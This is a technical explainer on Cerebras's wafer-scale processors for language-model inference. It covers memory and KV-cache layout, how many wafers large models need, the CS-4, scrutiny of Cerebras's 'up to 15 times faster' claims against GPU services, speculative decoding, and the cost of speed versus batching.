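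The KV cache needs its own method because it grows during decode. GPU software adds new entries at the end. On the wafer, this would send them all to the same row of cores, which would soon run out of memory while other rows had plenty. WaferLLM instead moves older entries to neighbouring rows to keep memory use even. This raised the longest text that Llama 3 8B could handle from 382 tokens to 137,548. A cache of that length takes about 18 GB, which together with 16 GB of weights uses most of the wafer's memory.

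#### Measured speed and energy

He and colleagues compared the WSE-2 with Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes on a 7-nanometre process. They report that the matrix-vector step alone was 606 times faster on the WSE-2 than on one A100 and 16 times more energy-efficient. The gain for a complete model was much smaller. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B with one user, a 4,000-token prompt and a 4,000-token answer.

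| System | Tokens per second | Energy per token (WSE-2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 | 78 | 0.92 |
| Eight A100s in one server | 260 | 2.22 |
| Sixteen A100s in two servers | 164 | 7.02 |
| One WSE-2 | 2,700 | 1 |

The wafer was about ten times as fast as the fastest GPU setup and used less than half the energy per token. A single A100 used slightly less energy than the wafer but was 35 times slower. Going from eight GPUs to sixteen slowed generation because the GPUs had to communicate over a network between two servers. These results are good evidence for the founders' argument about communication, but they come from a small model on hardware that both companies have since replaced.

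The model also used very little of the wafer's memory bandwidth. At about 20 petabytes per second, the WSE-2 could read the model's 16 GB of weights more than a million times a second. It generated 2,700 tokens a second, about 0.2 percent of that limit, while the single A100 reached about 60 percent of its own. In the early version of their paper, He and colleagues blame this partly on the small memory of each core, which forced them to put different layers in different regions of the wafer. The regions work in turn, which cut the chip's utilization to about a fifth. Enlarging the grid of cores used for each step from 420 by 420 to 660 by 660 slowed decode from 2,700 to 2,243 tokens per second because data had farther to travel.

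The energy results depend on the type of work. For large matrix-matrix multiplications, which dominate prefill, the WSE-2 was about eight times faster than an A100 but used more than three times as much energy. Serving one user at a time favours the wafer, because GPUs become much more efficient when they batch requests.

The study's figures for larger models are estimates. Qwen2-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 72 billion weights, doesn't fit in the WSE-2's memory, so the researchers ran some of its layers and scaled the result up to 840 tokens per second for the whole model. That estimate leaves out any delay from passing data between wafers.

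## How does it run models that do not fit on one wafer?

The WSE-3's 44 gigabytes (GB) of memory can hold 22 billion weights at 16 bits each, or 88 billion at four bits. The largest models of 2026 have trillions of weights, and each user's KV cache needs space too. For training, Cerebras can keep the weights in a separate memory and send them to the wafer a layer at a time, a method it calls weight streaming. For inference, it spreads the model over many wafers and keeps the weights there.

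### Why weight streaming is too slow for decode

In March 2024 Cerebras announced the CS-3, a computer built around one WSE-3, with up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory. Cerebras said the CS-3 could train models with up to 24 trillion weights. The external memory sends the model to the wafer one layer at a time, and the wafer applies each layer to a large batch of training text before the next one arrives.

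Everything that enters or leaves a WSE-3 passes through links that carry 150 GB per second, so the 140 GB of weights in Llama 3 70B would take 0.93 seconds to arrive. That is fast enough for training, where the wafer would rarely have to wait for weights. Processing a batch of a million tokens would take it about nine seconds at the 15.6 petaflops that Xie and colleagues give for its dense arithmetic.

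In decode, the wafer would need the same 140 GB to produce one token for each user, so no user could get more than about one token per second. A single B200 can read the same model from its own HBM up to 57 times a second. Batching would let a thousand users share each delivery of weights, but each would still wait almost a second per token. Even Mixtral 8×7B, which uses only 26 GB of its weights per token, would be limited to about six tokens per second.

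The links are slow because of how Cerebras makes the wafer. The 84 dies have to be identical for the wires between them to line up. Fast external links need bulky circuits near the wafer's edge, so Cerebras would have to put those circuits in every die, including those in the middle, which can't reach the outside. The circuits would take space from cores and memory, and the mesh would have to route around them. Xie and colleagues calculate that Nvidia gets 130 times as much bandwidth per millimetre of chip edge. One Blackwell GPU can exchange 900 GB per second with neighbouring GPUs, six times as much as an entire WSE-3.

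### Passing tokens down a line of wafers

The slow links also rule out tensor parallelism between wafers, because it needs large exchanges of data within every layer. That leaves pipelining, the layer-by-layer split that Cerebras uses for Llama 3 70B. After running its layers, a wafer sends the next wafer only the activations, the numbers that represent the token at that point. In Llama 3 70B, these 8,192 numbers take up 16 kilobytes. Transmitting them takes about a tenth of a microsecond, plus a fixed delay of about five microseconds between CS-3s.

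When a model split across several wafers serves a single user, only one wafer works at a time. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, compares the solution to an assembly line. While the third wafer processes a token for one request, the first and second work on two others. Each wafer can also process a small group of requests at once, which produces more tokens in total but slows the response to each user.

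Xie and colleagues object that this "goes against the entire ethos of the wafer", which works best when serving a few users very fast. A pipeline of 16 stages needs at least 16 requests to stay busy, and each request adds a KV cache to memory that is already mostly full of weights. According to Chieng, Cerebras divides its wafers into smaller stages than this, so it needs even more requests. The objection is more about cost than speed, because a user on a half-empty pipeline gets answers just as fast while the operator pays for idle wafers.

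### How many wafers a model needs

Suppose there is one request in progress for each wafer. Every request's cache is spread along the whole line, so on average each wafer gives up as much memory as one complete cache takes. The number of wafers needed is then:

wafers ≥ size of the weights ÷ (44 GB − size of one request's cache)

The table assumes a cache of 10.5 GB per request, the amount Llama 3 70B needs for 64,000 tokens at eight bits per number. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras plans for requests averaging about 64,000 tokens.

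| Model and precision | Weights | Wafers for weights alone | With one request per wafer | With 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion, 16 bits | 240 GB | 6 | 8 | 30 |
| 120 billion, 8 bits | 120 GB | 3 | 4 | 27 |
| 120 billion, 4 bits | 60 GB | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| 1 trillion, 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 46 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 trillion, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 23 | 30 | 47 |
| 1 trillion, 4 bits | 500 GB | 12 | 15 | 36 |

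Storing the weights in fewer bits helps a lot when there are few users, but it hardly matters with 100 requests on the smaller model, because the caches take up more than a terabyte.

Long prompts are harder to fit. A 128,000-token prompt takes up 42.9 GB of cache in Llama 3 70B at 16 bits per number. Keeping the pipeline full of such requests would leave about 1 GB per wafer for weights, so the model would need more than 120 wafers, even though its weights alone fit on four. Storing the cache at eight bits per number would cut the total to seven wafers. The design of a model's attention step can therefore matter more to Cerebras than how many weights the model has.

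Chieng's example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Chieng rounds this up to 3 trillion, which at four bits each take up 1,500 GB, or about 16 GB for each of the 93 layers. Only 24 of the layers use full attention and need a cache that grows with the text. The other 69 use linear attention, which stores a small summary of fixed size.

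Cerebras can put two linear-attention layers on each wafer, so those layers take 35 wafers. Each full-attention layer gets its own wafer, with about 28 GB left for caches, which brings the total to 59. The model's 1,500 GB would fit on 35 wafers if each wafer's 44 GB were filled completely. The other 24 are needed to keep layers whole and make room for caches.

The number of people those 59 wafers could serve depends on how compactly the model stores its keys and values. If each full-attention layer stored as much per token as a layer of Llama 3 70B does, an eight-bit cache for 256,000 tokens, the length Chieng assumes, would take about 0.5 GB per layer. About 53 requests would fit, slightly fewer than one per wafer. Models that compress their keys and values can fit several times as many.

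SemiAnalysis similarly estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, would need a minimum of about 20 wafers with a million-token context window (the most text a model can handle at once). Serving 256 simultaneous requests would take about 40 wafers.

Each CS-3 also comes with a server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for storing caches off the wafer. It could hold the caches of conversations that are waiting for the user's next message, but a cache has to be back on the wafer before decode can continue. Moving 10.5 GB over the wafer's links takes about 70 milliseconds.

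### What Cerebras discloses about the models it serves

In May 2026, the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public cloud was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion weights. Larger models, up to GLM 4.7 with 355 billion, were available only as previews. Xie and colleagues concluded that Cerebras could serve only "relatively small models" economically, at least judging by its public offerings.

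Cerebras soon served much larger models. On 19 May, Cerebras (2026) announced trials of Kimi K2.6 for business customers. It was the first trillion-parameter open-weight model the company had served. In August, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware in its Ultrafast mode. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) lists it among "multi-trillion-parameter models". These deployments show that the wafers can run very large models, but not whether they do so economically.

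Cerebras says it stores Kimi K2.6's weights in four bits, the precision in which Moonshot released them, and calculates in 16 bits. The smaller format therefore saves memory without making the model less accurate than the released version. Chieng's Kimi K3 example also uses four-bit weights, with an eight-bit cache.

Context length has been a tighter constraint. Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens per request in May. Xie and colleagues recorded about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median prompt of about 96,000 tokens, with nearly half over 128,000. They argue that Cerebras's planning figure of 64,000 tokens is low because the service's 128,000-token limit keeps longer requests away. Their sample covers only coding agents, but coding is also the leading example in Cerebras's pitch to investors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SemiAnalysis expected OpenAI to offer a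 context of 256,000 tokens on Cerebras instead of the model's full million, to save cache memory.

### Why the next wafer may not hold much more

The WSE-3 has about 50 percent more transistors than the WSE-2 but only 4 GB more memory, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Xie and colleagues report that SRAM cells in the most common 3-nanometre process are no smaller than in the 5-nanometre one, and they expect no improvement at 2 nanometres. They consider Cerebras the company most exposed to this, because SRAM is its chip's main attraction. Nvidia plans to stack extra SRAM on top of its Groq chips to get around the problem.

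Cerebras responded in August at Hot Chips, an engineering conference, that SRAM "already scales economically" to the largest models because a customer can add wafers. It also plans to stack DRAM on the wafer in the CS-6, which it began developing in 2024. Cerebras expects the CS-6 to run the same models with about a tenth as much equipment.

That would solve much of the capacity problem, but the CS-6 is at least two generations away. The CS-5 comes first, in 2027, with a new wafer whose memory capacity Cerebras didn't give in its conference account. DRAM is slower than SRAM, so the CS-6's speed will depend on the connection between the two layers. Xie and colleagues doubt the timeline. Manufacturers already bond wafers, but they normally cut the result into small chips. Cerebras would have to keep a bonded pair intact across 215 millimetres as it heats and cools.

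### What the CS-4 changes

The CS-4, which Cerebras (2026) introduced on 18 August, holds three WSE-3 Turbo processors in one rack. Cerebras advertises six times the computing power and memory bandwidth of a CS-3. The CS-3 has one wafer, so the advertised gain per wafer is twofold.

| | CS-3, one wafer | CS-4, per wafer | CS-4, three wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
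| External links | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | as low as 2 | as low as 2 |

*PB/s is petabytes per second.*

In a CS-3 cluster, data passes between wafers through network switches. SemiAnalysis reports that the CS-4 cuts the delay from five microseconds to three. Cerebras also offers direct links that connect wafers in a chain and cut the delay to two microseconds.

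The shorter delay matters most for large models. Each token of Kimi K3 has to travel through all 59 wafers and back to the first. At five microseconds per hop, the trip takes 295 microseconds, which would limit the system to about 3,400 passes per second even if the calculations took no time. At two microseconds, the limit rises to about 8,500. Cerebras can generate more than one token per pass by using speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together.

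Cerebras says these faster links will let the CS-4 support models with more than 50 trillion parameters (weights). At four bits each, the weights would take up 25,000 GB and fill at least 569 wafers, or 190 CS-4 racks, with no room left for caches. SemiAnalysis puts a rack's power at 125 to 135 kilowatts, so 190 racks would draw roughly 25 megawatts. Each pass would spend 1.1 milliseconds moving between wafers, which allows about 880 passes per second. The claim is therefore technically plausible, but the system would need hundreds of simultaneous requests to keep its wafers busy.

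The CS-4 doesn't reduce the number of wafers a model needs, because each wafer still has 44 GB of memory. It also doesn't make weight streaming practical for decode, because Llama 3 70B's weights would still take almost half a second to arrive over the faster links. SemiAnalysis thinks the links are still too slow to spread the experts of one layer over several wafers, so pipelining remains the only workable method.

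The CS-4's new link hardware makes it easier to combine wafers with other companies' chips. Cerebras plans to let those chips do prefill. SemiAnalysis reports that Cerebras also claims to support splitting each layer, with HBM machines storing the KV caches and running attention while the wafers do the rest. This would free most of the wafers' memory for weights, but each token's data would cross between the machines twice per layer. For the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B, at three microseconds per crossing, that adds about half a millisecond per pass and limits the system to roughly 2,000 passes per second.

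## Is inference on it 15 times faster than on GPUs?

In its prospectus, Cerebras claims to run inference "up to 15 times" faster than "leading GPU-based solutions", based on tests of "leading open-source models". In April 2026 that was accurate for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Cerebras also leads on newer models, but it is usually only two to seven times as fast as the fastest GPU service.

### The chart behind the claim

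Cerebras supports the claim with a bar chart of five open-weight models. On Llama 3.3 70B, its service produced 2,457 tokens per second for one user, 15 times the 164 produced by the fastest GPU service. The ratio was between about three and five on Qwen3 235B, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, and at most 2.2 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Two further charts compare Cerebras only with large cloud companies. Four of these companies, including Amazon and Google, ran Llama 3.3 70B at 62 to 164 tokens per second. On gpt-oss-120b, Cerebras reached 1,735 tokens per second, 3.8 times the 458 of the fastest large cloud company.

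The GPU speeds come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that run them. Cerebras measured its own speeds on the same day, 14 April 2026. Its figures are probably close to what an outsider would have found, since Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists Cerebras at 1,652 tokens per second on that model, 5 percent below Cerebras's own figure.

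The 15-times figure comes from Llama 3.3 70B, a weak choice for a claim about 2026. Meta released the model in December 2024, and Xie and colleagues noted in May that Cerebras had deprecated the 70-billion-weight Llama on its public cloud, possibly because it cost too much to serve.

Still, the prospectus claim is more careful than an earlier one. In an Amazon press release from March 2026, Cerebras described its chip as "more than 20 times faster than the competition". When Cerebras (2026) announced its IPO filing a month later, it claimed "up to 15 times" and noted that results vary. Companies are legally liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, which may explain the change.

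### How the benchmark works

Artificial Analysis tests a service the way a customer would use it. It sends a prompt over the internet, by default 10,000 tokens long, and times the reply. The time to first token covers the network, any queue and prefill. The output speed is the rate at which tokens then reach that one user. Together they determine the wait:

total wait = time to first token + tokens in the reply ÷ output speed

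A reasoning model writes out its working before its answer, so the user may wait a long time for the answer's first token. Artificial Analysis also measures this wait. With gpt-oss-120b set to reason at length, it was 1.60 seconds on Cerebras, 3.98 on SambaNova (another chip designer) and 4.87 on Groq.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* also times complete tasks. Cerebras took 0.9 minutes per task, while Microsoft's Azure, the fastest of the large clouds, took 3.8 minutes, a little over four times as long.

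These tests measure how fast the services on sale are, which is what most customers want to know, but not how fast a GPU could run. An operator can batch many users together to get more tokens from each GPU or serve a few users quickly, a choice Xie and colleagues compare to one between a bus and a Ferrari.

SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* shows how far operators can take the first option. One B200 produced 44,489 tokens per second in total while giving each user 50, so it served nearly 900 users at once. A provider that ran its GPUs this way would look 33 times slower than Cerebras in Artificial Analysis's listing, mostly because of that choice. When the gpt-oss models came out, NVIDIA advertised total throughput of 1.5 million tokens per second for a rack of 72 GPUs.

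Traffic also affects the result. Artificial Analysis tested Cerebras on Kimi K2.6 through a private endpoint. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Cerebras kept the model off its public service because traffic there is unpredictable and one user can take over a whole cluster. Rivals that sold the model publicly had to handle that traffic during their tests.

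### The record since 2024

Cerebras has published many figures for its speed advantage since it opened its inference service. Its August 2024 launch announcement, which TechPowerUp reproduces, claimed 20 times the speed of GPU services in large clouds. Two months later, Cerebras raised its speed on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 2,100 tokens per second. In its review of 2025, the company recalled claiming a 57-fold lead early that year. TensorFeed's *Wafer scale vs GPU* (2026) gives the Llama 4 Maverick figures from May 2025.

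| Date | Model | Cerebras, tokens per second | Who measured Cerebras | Compared with | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 450 | Cerebras | GPUs in large clouds | 20 |
| October 2024 | Llama 70B | 2,100 | Artificial Analysis | Fastest GPU service | 16 |
| October 2024 | Llama 70B | 2,100 | Artificial Analysis | Large clouds | 68 |
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek R1 Llama 70B | Over 1,500 | Not stated | "GPUs" | 57 |
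| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,522 | Artificial Analysis | Nvidia's own tuned Blackwell system, 1,038 | 2.4 |
| April 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | 2,457 | Cerebras | Fastest GPU service, 164 | 15 |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 981 | Artificial Analysis | Next-fastest GPU cloud | 6.7 |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 981 | Artificial Analysis | Median service | 23 |
| 2026, live listing | gpt-oss-120b | 1,652 | Artificial Analysis | Eigen AI, 681 | 2.4 |
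| August 2026 | gpt-oss-120b on the CS-4 | Over 4,400 | Cerebras | Unnamed GPU systems | Up to 30 |

*Eigen AI appears to run on GPUs.*

#### Choosing the competitor

The multiple depends more on which service Cerebras is compared with than on Cerebras's own speed. Both Kimi K2.6 multiples that Cerebras published come from tests on a single day, 6 May. VentureBeat adds that the slowest service was more than 65 times slower than Cerebras. Cerebras also compared how long services took to complete a reply to a 10,000-token prompt. Its own took 5.6 seconds, while Moonshot AI's official service took 163.7 seconds, 29 times as long. Clarifai, the nearest competitor on that measure, took a little over six times as long as Cerebras.

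Speeds vary similarly in Artificial Analysis's gpt-oss-120b listing, where the fastest of 16 services is about 30 times as fast as the slowest. A company could therefore support almost any multiple up to 30 by choosing which competitor to compare itself with. Specialist GPU services are much faster than the large clouds. Clarifai's own page, *Top LLM inference providers compared*, lists its GPU service at 544 tokens per second on this model, with the first token after 0.32 seconds.

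#### Choosing the model

Llama 3.3 70B is close to a worst case for GPUs because it uses all 70 billion weights for every token. The gpt-oss-120b model has a mixture-of-experts design and uses only about 5 billion of its 120 billion weights per token, stored at about four bits each. The processor therefore reads dozens of times less data per token than it does for Llama.

GPU services speed up, as the bandwidth bound predicts, with their best speed rising from 164 tokens per second on the Llama model to 681 on gpt-oss-120b. Cerebras slows from 2,457 to about 1,700, which suggests that reading weights was not what limited the wafer's speed on the Llama model. Most large open-weight models now use mixture-of-experts designs, so the smaller multiples are a better guide to current models than the 15-fold figure.

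#### The best GPU test

The Llama 4 Maverick result is the most useful comparison of the hardware, because Nvidia set up its own system to serve one user as fast as possible. Nvidia's server, which had eight B200s, reached 1,038 tokens per second, and Cerebras was 2.4 times faster. Even so, TensorFeed warns readers to treat the exact multiples as "vendor-favorable".

This comparison is over a year old, and engineers have continued to work on single-user speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) includes an August article on very fast service from Nvidia's B200 and GB300 GPUs. Xie and colleagues report that a GB300 rack delivers 100 times the throughput of H100s at 120 tokens per second per user, so a multiple measured against an H100 service soon goes out of date.

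#### The CS-4's "up to 30 times"

When Cerebras introduced the CS-4, it said that each user of gpt-oss-120b would get over 4,400 tokens per second, and called this "up to 30 times faster than GPU solutions". The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* points out that the company didn't name the GPU systems in the comparison.

For the CS-4 to be 30 times faster than a GPU system, the GPU system would have to run at about 147 tokens per second. All four large clouds in the prospectus's chart for this model were faster than that, and the slowest ran at 241 tokens per second. The CS-4 would be 6.5 times faster than Eigen AI, which ran at 681.

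The 30-times figure may simply be double the earlier 15-times figure. Cerebras writes that the CS-4 is up to twice as fast as the CS-3 and that this raises the advantage to 30 times. But the 15-times figure came from Llama 3.3 70B, and the CS-3's lead on gpt-oss-120b was much smaller.

The 4,400 is also 2.7 times the speed that Artificial Analysis measured on Cerebras's existing service. If the CS-4 is at most twice as fast, Cerebras must have tested it under easier conditions, perhaps with shorter prompts. The doubling is credible, and SemiAnalysis also expects twice the speed per user. Cerebras's launch post also claims more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion weights, a figure the company extrapolated from internal tests.

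### Why 2,625 times the bandwidth gives 15 times the speed

A caption in the prospectus describes 2,625 times the memory bandwidth as "resulting in" up to 15 times the speed. Most of the bandwidth advantage does not translate into faster inference, and Llama 3.3 70B illustrates why.

With 16-bit weights, memory bandwidth limits one B200 to 57 tokens per second and the WSE-3 to 150,000, which is 2,625 times as many. Cerebras reached 2,457, about 1/61 of the WSE-3's limit. The fastest GPU service reached 164, about 2.9 times the limit for one B200, which is possible if it split the model over several GPUs or stored the weights in fewer bits. Together, these two differences reduce Cerebras's advantage from 2,625 times to 15 times.

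The wafer's sixtyfold loss needs more explanation than the GPU operator's part. At 2,457 tokens per second, each token takes 407 microseconds. The table gives rough minimum times for the work of producing a token, using hardware figures from earlier sections and assuming that the model occupies four wafers.

| Work for one pass through the model | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Reading all the weights, if every core worked at once | 7 microseconds |
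| Arithmetic, if every core worked at once | 9 microseconds |
| Arithmetic, with one layer's cores working at a time | 180 microseconds |
| Combining results across the cores of each layer | About 140 microseconds |
| Passing the token between wafers | 20 microseconds |

#### Arithmetic

The wafer can read weights faster than it can use them. Xie and colleagues calculate that it does 0.74 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Decode at 16 bits needs about one operation per byte, so arithmetic limits its speed before memory bandwidth does. The wafer's lead in arithmetic is also far smaller than its lead in bandwidth. Xie and colleagues compare its 15.6 petaflops with 13.5 for one B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, and 35 for one Rubin. The GPU figures are for four-bit numbers and the wafer's are for 16-bit, which somewhat favors the GPUs, though many services now use four bits.

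The bigger loss comes from how the model is laid out across the wafers. Each of the four wafers holds 20 layers, and each layer's weights stay in their own group of cores. A token must pass through the layers in order, so only about a twentieth of a wafer can work on it at any moment. Arithmetic that would otherwise take nine microseconds therefore takes 180. The other cores can serve other users in the meantime, which raises throughput but doesn't make the response faster for any one user.

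#### Communication and synchronisation

The cores in a layer must add up their partial results and send the total back out before the next step can start, so they all wait for the slowest message. A group covering a twentieth of the wafer is about 210 cores wide, and a message takes about 0.2 microseconds to cross it. With eight crossings in each of 80 layers, the total delay is about 140 microseconds.

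The links between wafers add little time here, at five microseconds for each of four trips. They add more for larger models. Kimi K2.6 runs on about 20 CS-3s, according to VentureBeat, so the links add about 100 microseconds to each pass. At 981 tokens per second, that is still no more than a tenth of the time each pass takes.

These estimates add up to about 340 microseconds, fairly close to the measured 407. They leave out reading the KV cache and choosing each token, and the real software surely falls short of the ideal in other ways. But they explain why more memory bandwidth alone would barely help. They also fit the CS-4's claimed doubling, because doubling the clock speed halves the time for both arithmetic and sending messages across the wafer.

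### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding complicates the comparison because it can yield several tokens per pass of the large model. A small "draft" model proposes tokens, and the large model checks them, keeps those before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own token and discards the rest. Each pass therefore yields at least one token, and with the usual checking rules the output is statistically the same as the large model would have produced alone.

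If the draft model makes *k* guesses and each has a probability *a* of being right, the average yield is:

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

Four guesses that are each right 80 percent of the time give 3.4 tokens per pass, compared with 1.9 if each is right 50 percent of the time. Predictable text, such as routine program code, therefore comes out faster than unusual text, and the result of a speed test depends partly on its prompts.

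Cerebras and Nvidia both use speculative decoding. Cerebras credits it and custom software for its speed on Kimi K2.6, and its prospectus lists training draft models among the services it offers customers. Nvidia trained a draft model for its Llama 4 Maverick test.

In principle, speculative decoding should help a lightly loaded GPU more than a wafer. The GPU's arithmetic units are mostly idle while it reads weights, so checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one. On the wafer, the cores holding a layer are already busy, so checking five tokens could take them up to five times as long. The wafer gains mainly by making fewer passes through the layers, which spreads the communication delays over more tokens.

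This advantage shrinks on a GPU that is serving hundreds of people, because other users' requests already occupy the arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. It also shrinks with mixture-of-experts models. Each guessed token may need different experts, so the GPU has more weights to read, whereas on the wafer the cores holding those experts can work at the same time. A GPU service that sells cheap throughput therefore gets less from speculative decoding than Nvidia did in its tuned test, which is another reason the multiples in the table vary so much.

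### Long prompts

Coding agents often send prompts much longer than the benchmark's 10,000 tokens, and in May many were too long for Cerebras's public service to accept. Longer prompts require more prefill, which is limited by arithmetic and gives the wafer less of an advantage. Cerebras claims to be fastest at both prefill and decode but concedes in its prospectus that its relative lead is much greater in decode.

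Longer prompts slow decode too, because the KV cache grows. They may be one reason Cerebras's speed on gpt-oss-120b looks lower now than at the model's release. Cerebras (2025) advertised up to 3,000 tokens per second in August 2025, nearly twice what Artificial Analysis reports now. Since then, Artificial Analysis has made 10,000 tokens its default prompt length to better reflect real use. The advertised speed may also have been a best case that few users saw.

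### Answer quality and standard tests

A provider can make a model faster by storing its weights in fewer bits than the developer intended, but this may make its answers worse. Artificial Analysis now checks for this with its Endpoint Accuracy Index. It runs the same three tests on every service, covering the use of software tools, expert-level questions and reasoning over long texts, and reports each score as a percentage of a reference service's.

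There is no obvious reason to expect worse answers from Cerebras than from GPU services. It launched its service with all calculations at 16 bits, and it runs Kimi K2.6 with the four-bit weights that Moonshot released. If anything, some speed comparisons disadvantage Cerebras, because a GPU service that compresses a model further has less data to read.

A bigger gap is that the evidence doesn't show how many people can get the advertised speed at once. MLPerf, the chip industry's standard set of benchmarks, is designed to test this kind of capacity by fixing the model, the required accuracy and often the response time, then measuring how much work a system completes. Cerebras doesn't cite MLPerf for any of its multiples, relying instead on Artificial Analysis and internal tests. SemiAnalysis's benchmark varies the number of users to trace the trade-off between speed and throughput, but its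 gpt-oss-120b ranking covers only GPUs, one from Nvidia and one from AMD.

### When the claim holds

Fifteen times faster is a fair figure for a customer who wants a dense model such as Llama 3.3 70B, sends prompts of moderate length and would otherwise buy from a large cloud company. Cerebras is realistically about two times faster on gpt-oss-120b and about seven times faster on Kimi K2.6 for a customer who chooses one of these mixture-of-experts models and is willing to use the fastest specialist GPU service. A company that can tune its own GPUs for single-user speed can expect a difference at the lower end of that range, if the Maverick result is still a good guide.

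Many people would notice a larger difference if they switched to Cerebras, because they don't currently use a fast GPU service. Cerebras cites Artificial Analysis speeds of around 60 tokens per second for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A customer who moved from one of those to Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras would get text about 16 times faster. But they would also be changing models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware. Customers couldn't get the same gain with Claude Opus unless Anthropic chose to offer it on Cerebras.

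## What does the extra speed cost, and will users pay for it?

GPUs produce tokens more cheaply than Cerebras's wafers at ordinary speeds. Few GPU systems can give each user of a very large model more than about 200 tokens per second, and at those speeds a wafer may be cheaper if Cerebras keeps it busy. People already pay steep surcharges for faster answers, but the speeds they have paid for so far are well below what Cerebras offers.

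### How batching makes tokens cheaper

When a GPU reads a model's weights, it can use that one reading to produce a token for every user in the batch. The users then share its cost. But each user has a separate KV cache, and Patel and Singh point out that attention stays limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch is. Each extra user therefore slows everyone down a little:

time per token = (size of the weights + users × size of one cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

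The table applies this to one B200 running a 70-billion-weight model at eight bits per weight (70 GB), with 4,000 tokens of conversation (1.3 GB) per user. The cost formula, from Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, divides the GPU's hourly price, assumed here to be $4, by the tokens it produces in an hour.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
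|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 112 | $9.90 |
| 8 | 100 | 796 | $1.40 |
| 32 | 72 | 2,294 | $0.48 |
| 80 | 46 | 3,678 | $0.30 |

Serving 80 users at once instead of one cuts each user's speed by 59 percent and the cost of a token by 97 percent. Most of the saving comes from adding the first few users, who barely slow each other down. A real GPU would fall short of these speeds, but its curve has the same shape.

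At 80 users, the GPU's 180 GB of memory is almost full. If each user had a 128,000-token conversation instead, only two users' caches would fit, and a million tokens would cost about $11. Memory capacity therefore limits how cheaply a GPU can serve tokens. SemiAnalysis compared two Nvidia racks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with 192 GB per GPU and one with 288 GB. In the middle of the curve, the rack with more memory gave 2.31 times the performance per dollar, even though each of its GPUs cost 20 percent more to own and run.

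### Where each kind of hardware does best

A wafer gains much less from batching than a GPU does. Arithmetic limits its speed even with one user, so batching ten users gives the cores that hold each layer roughly ten times the work. Cerebras raises throughput mainly by filling the pipeline, and adding users slows each one only slightly until the pipeline or the memory is full. With Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, four wafers have room for only about 27 caches of 4,000 tokens each. SemiAnalysis concludes that an operator can tune GPUs for anything from high throughput to high speed, while the wafer suits only high speed.

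No independent benchmark appears to have measured both curves. InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public throughput benchmark, covers GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. SemiAnalysis has announced plans to add Google's TPUs and newer chips from both companies, but the announced additions don't include Cerebras. So the GPU figures below are measured, and the wafer figures are estimated.

Inference on GPUs is extremely cheap when each user receives tokens slowly. SemiAnalysis measured a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per GPU in a 72-GPU Nvidia rack running Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of Kimi K2.6. At $4 per GPU-hour, that is about 9 cents per million tokens.

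Higher speed raises the cost sharply. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives July 2026 figures for running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, a million tokens cost $1.41 on Nvidia's B300, $2.10 on a GB300 rack and $5.92 on the older GB200 rack. AMD's MI355X couldn't reach that speed. With the long, repeated prompts that coding agents send, none of the four GPU systems with results could reach it either.

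SemiAnalysis estimates that handling 256 simultaneous requests on the same model would take about 40 wafer-scale systems, which would cost over $20 million and draw a megawatt of power. Spread over four years, $20 million of equipment comes to $571 an hour, and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $100 an hour. If each user gets 1,000 tokens per second, about what Artificial Analysis measured for Cerebras on Kimi K2.6, the cost per million tokens depends on how many of the 256 places are in use and what the operator pays for each system.

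| Cost of each system | All 256 places in use | A quarter in use |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0.73 | $2.91 |
| $1.5 million | $1.97 | $7.87 |

These figures are probably too low. They leave out prefill, buildings and staff, and nobody has published a test in which 256 users all got full speed. SemiAnalysis's GPU cost estimates include more of the expense of running a data centre. Even so, a busy set of wafers could plausibly deliver 1,000 tokens per second for about what GPUs cost at 200 tokens per second. The cost would be higher if the wafers sat mostly idle, which is a risk because demand for interactive services rises and falls through the day.

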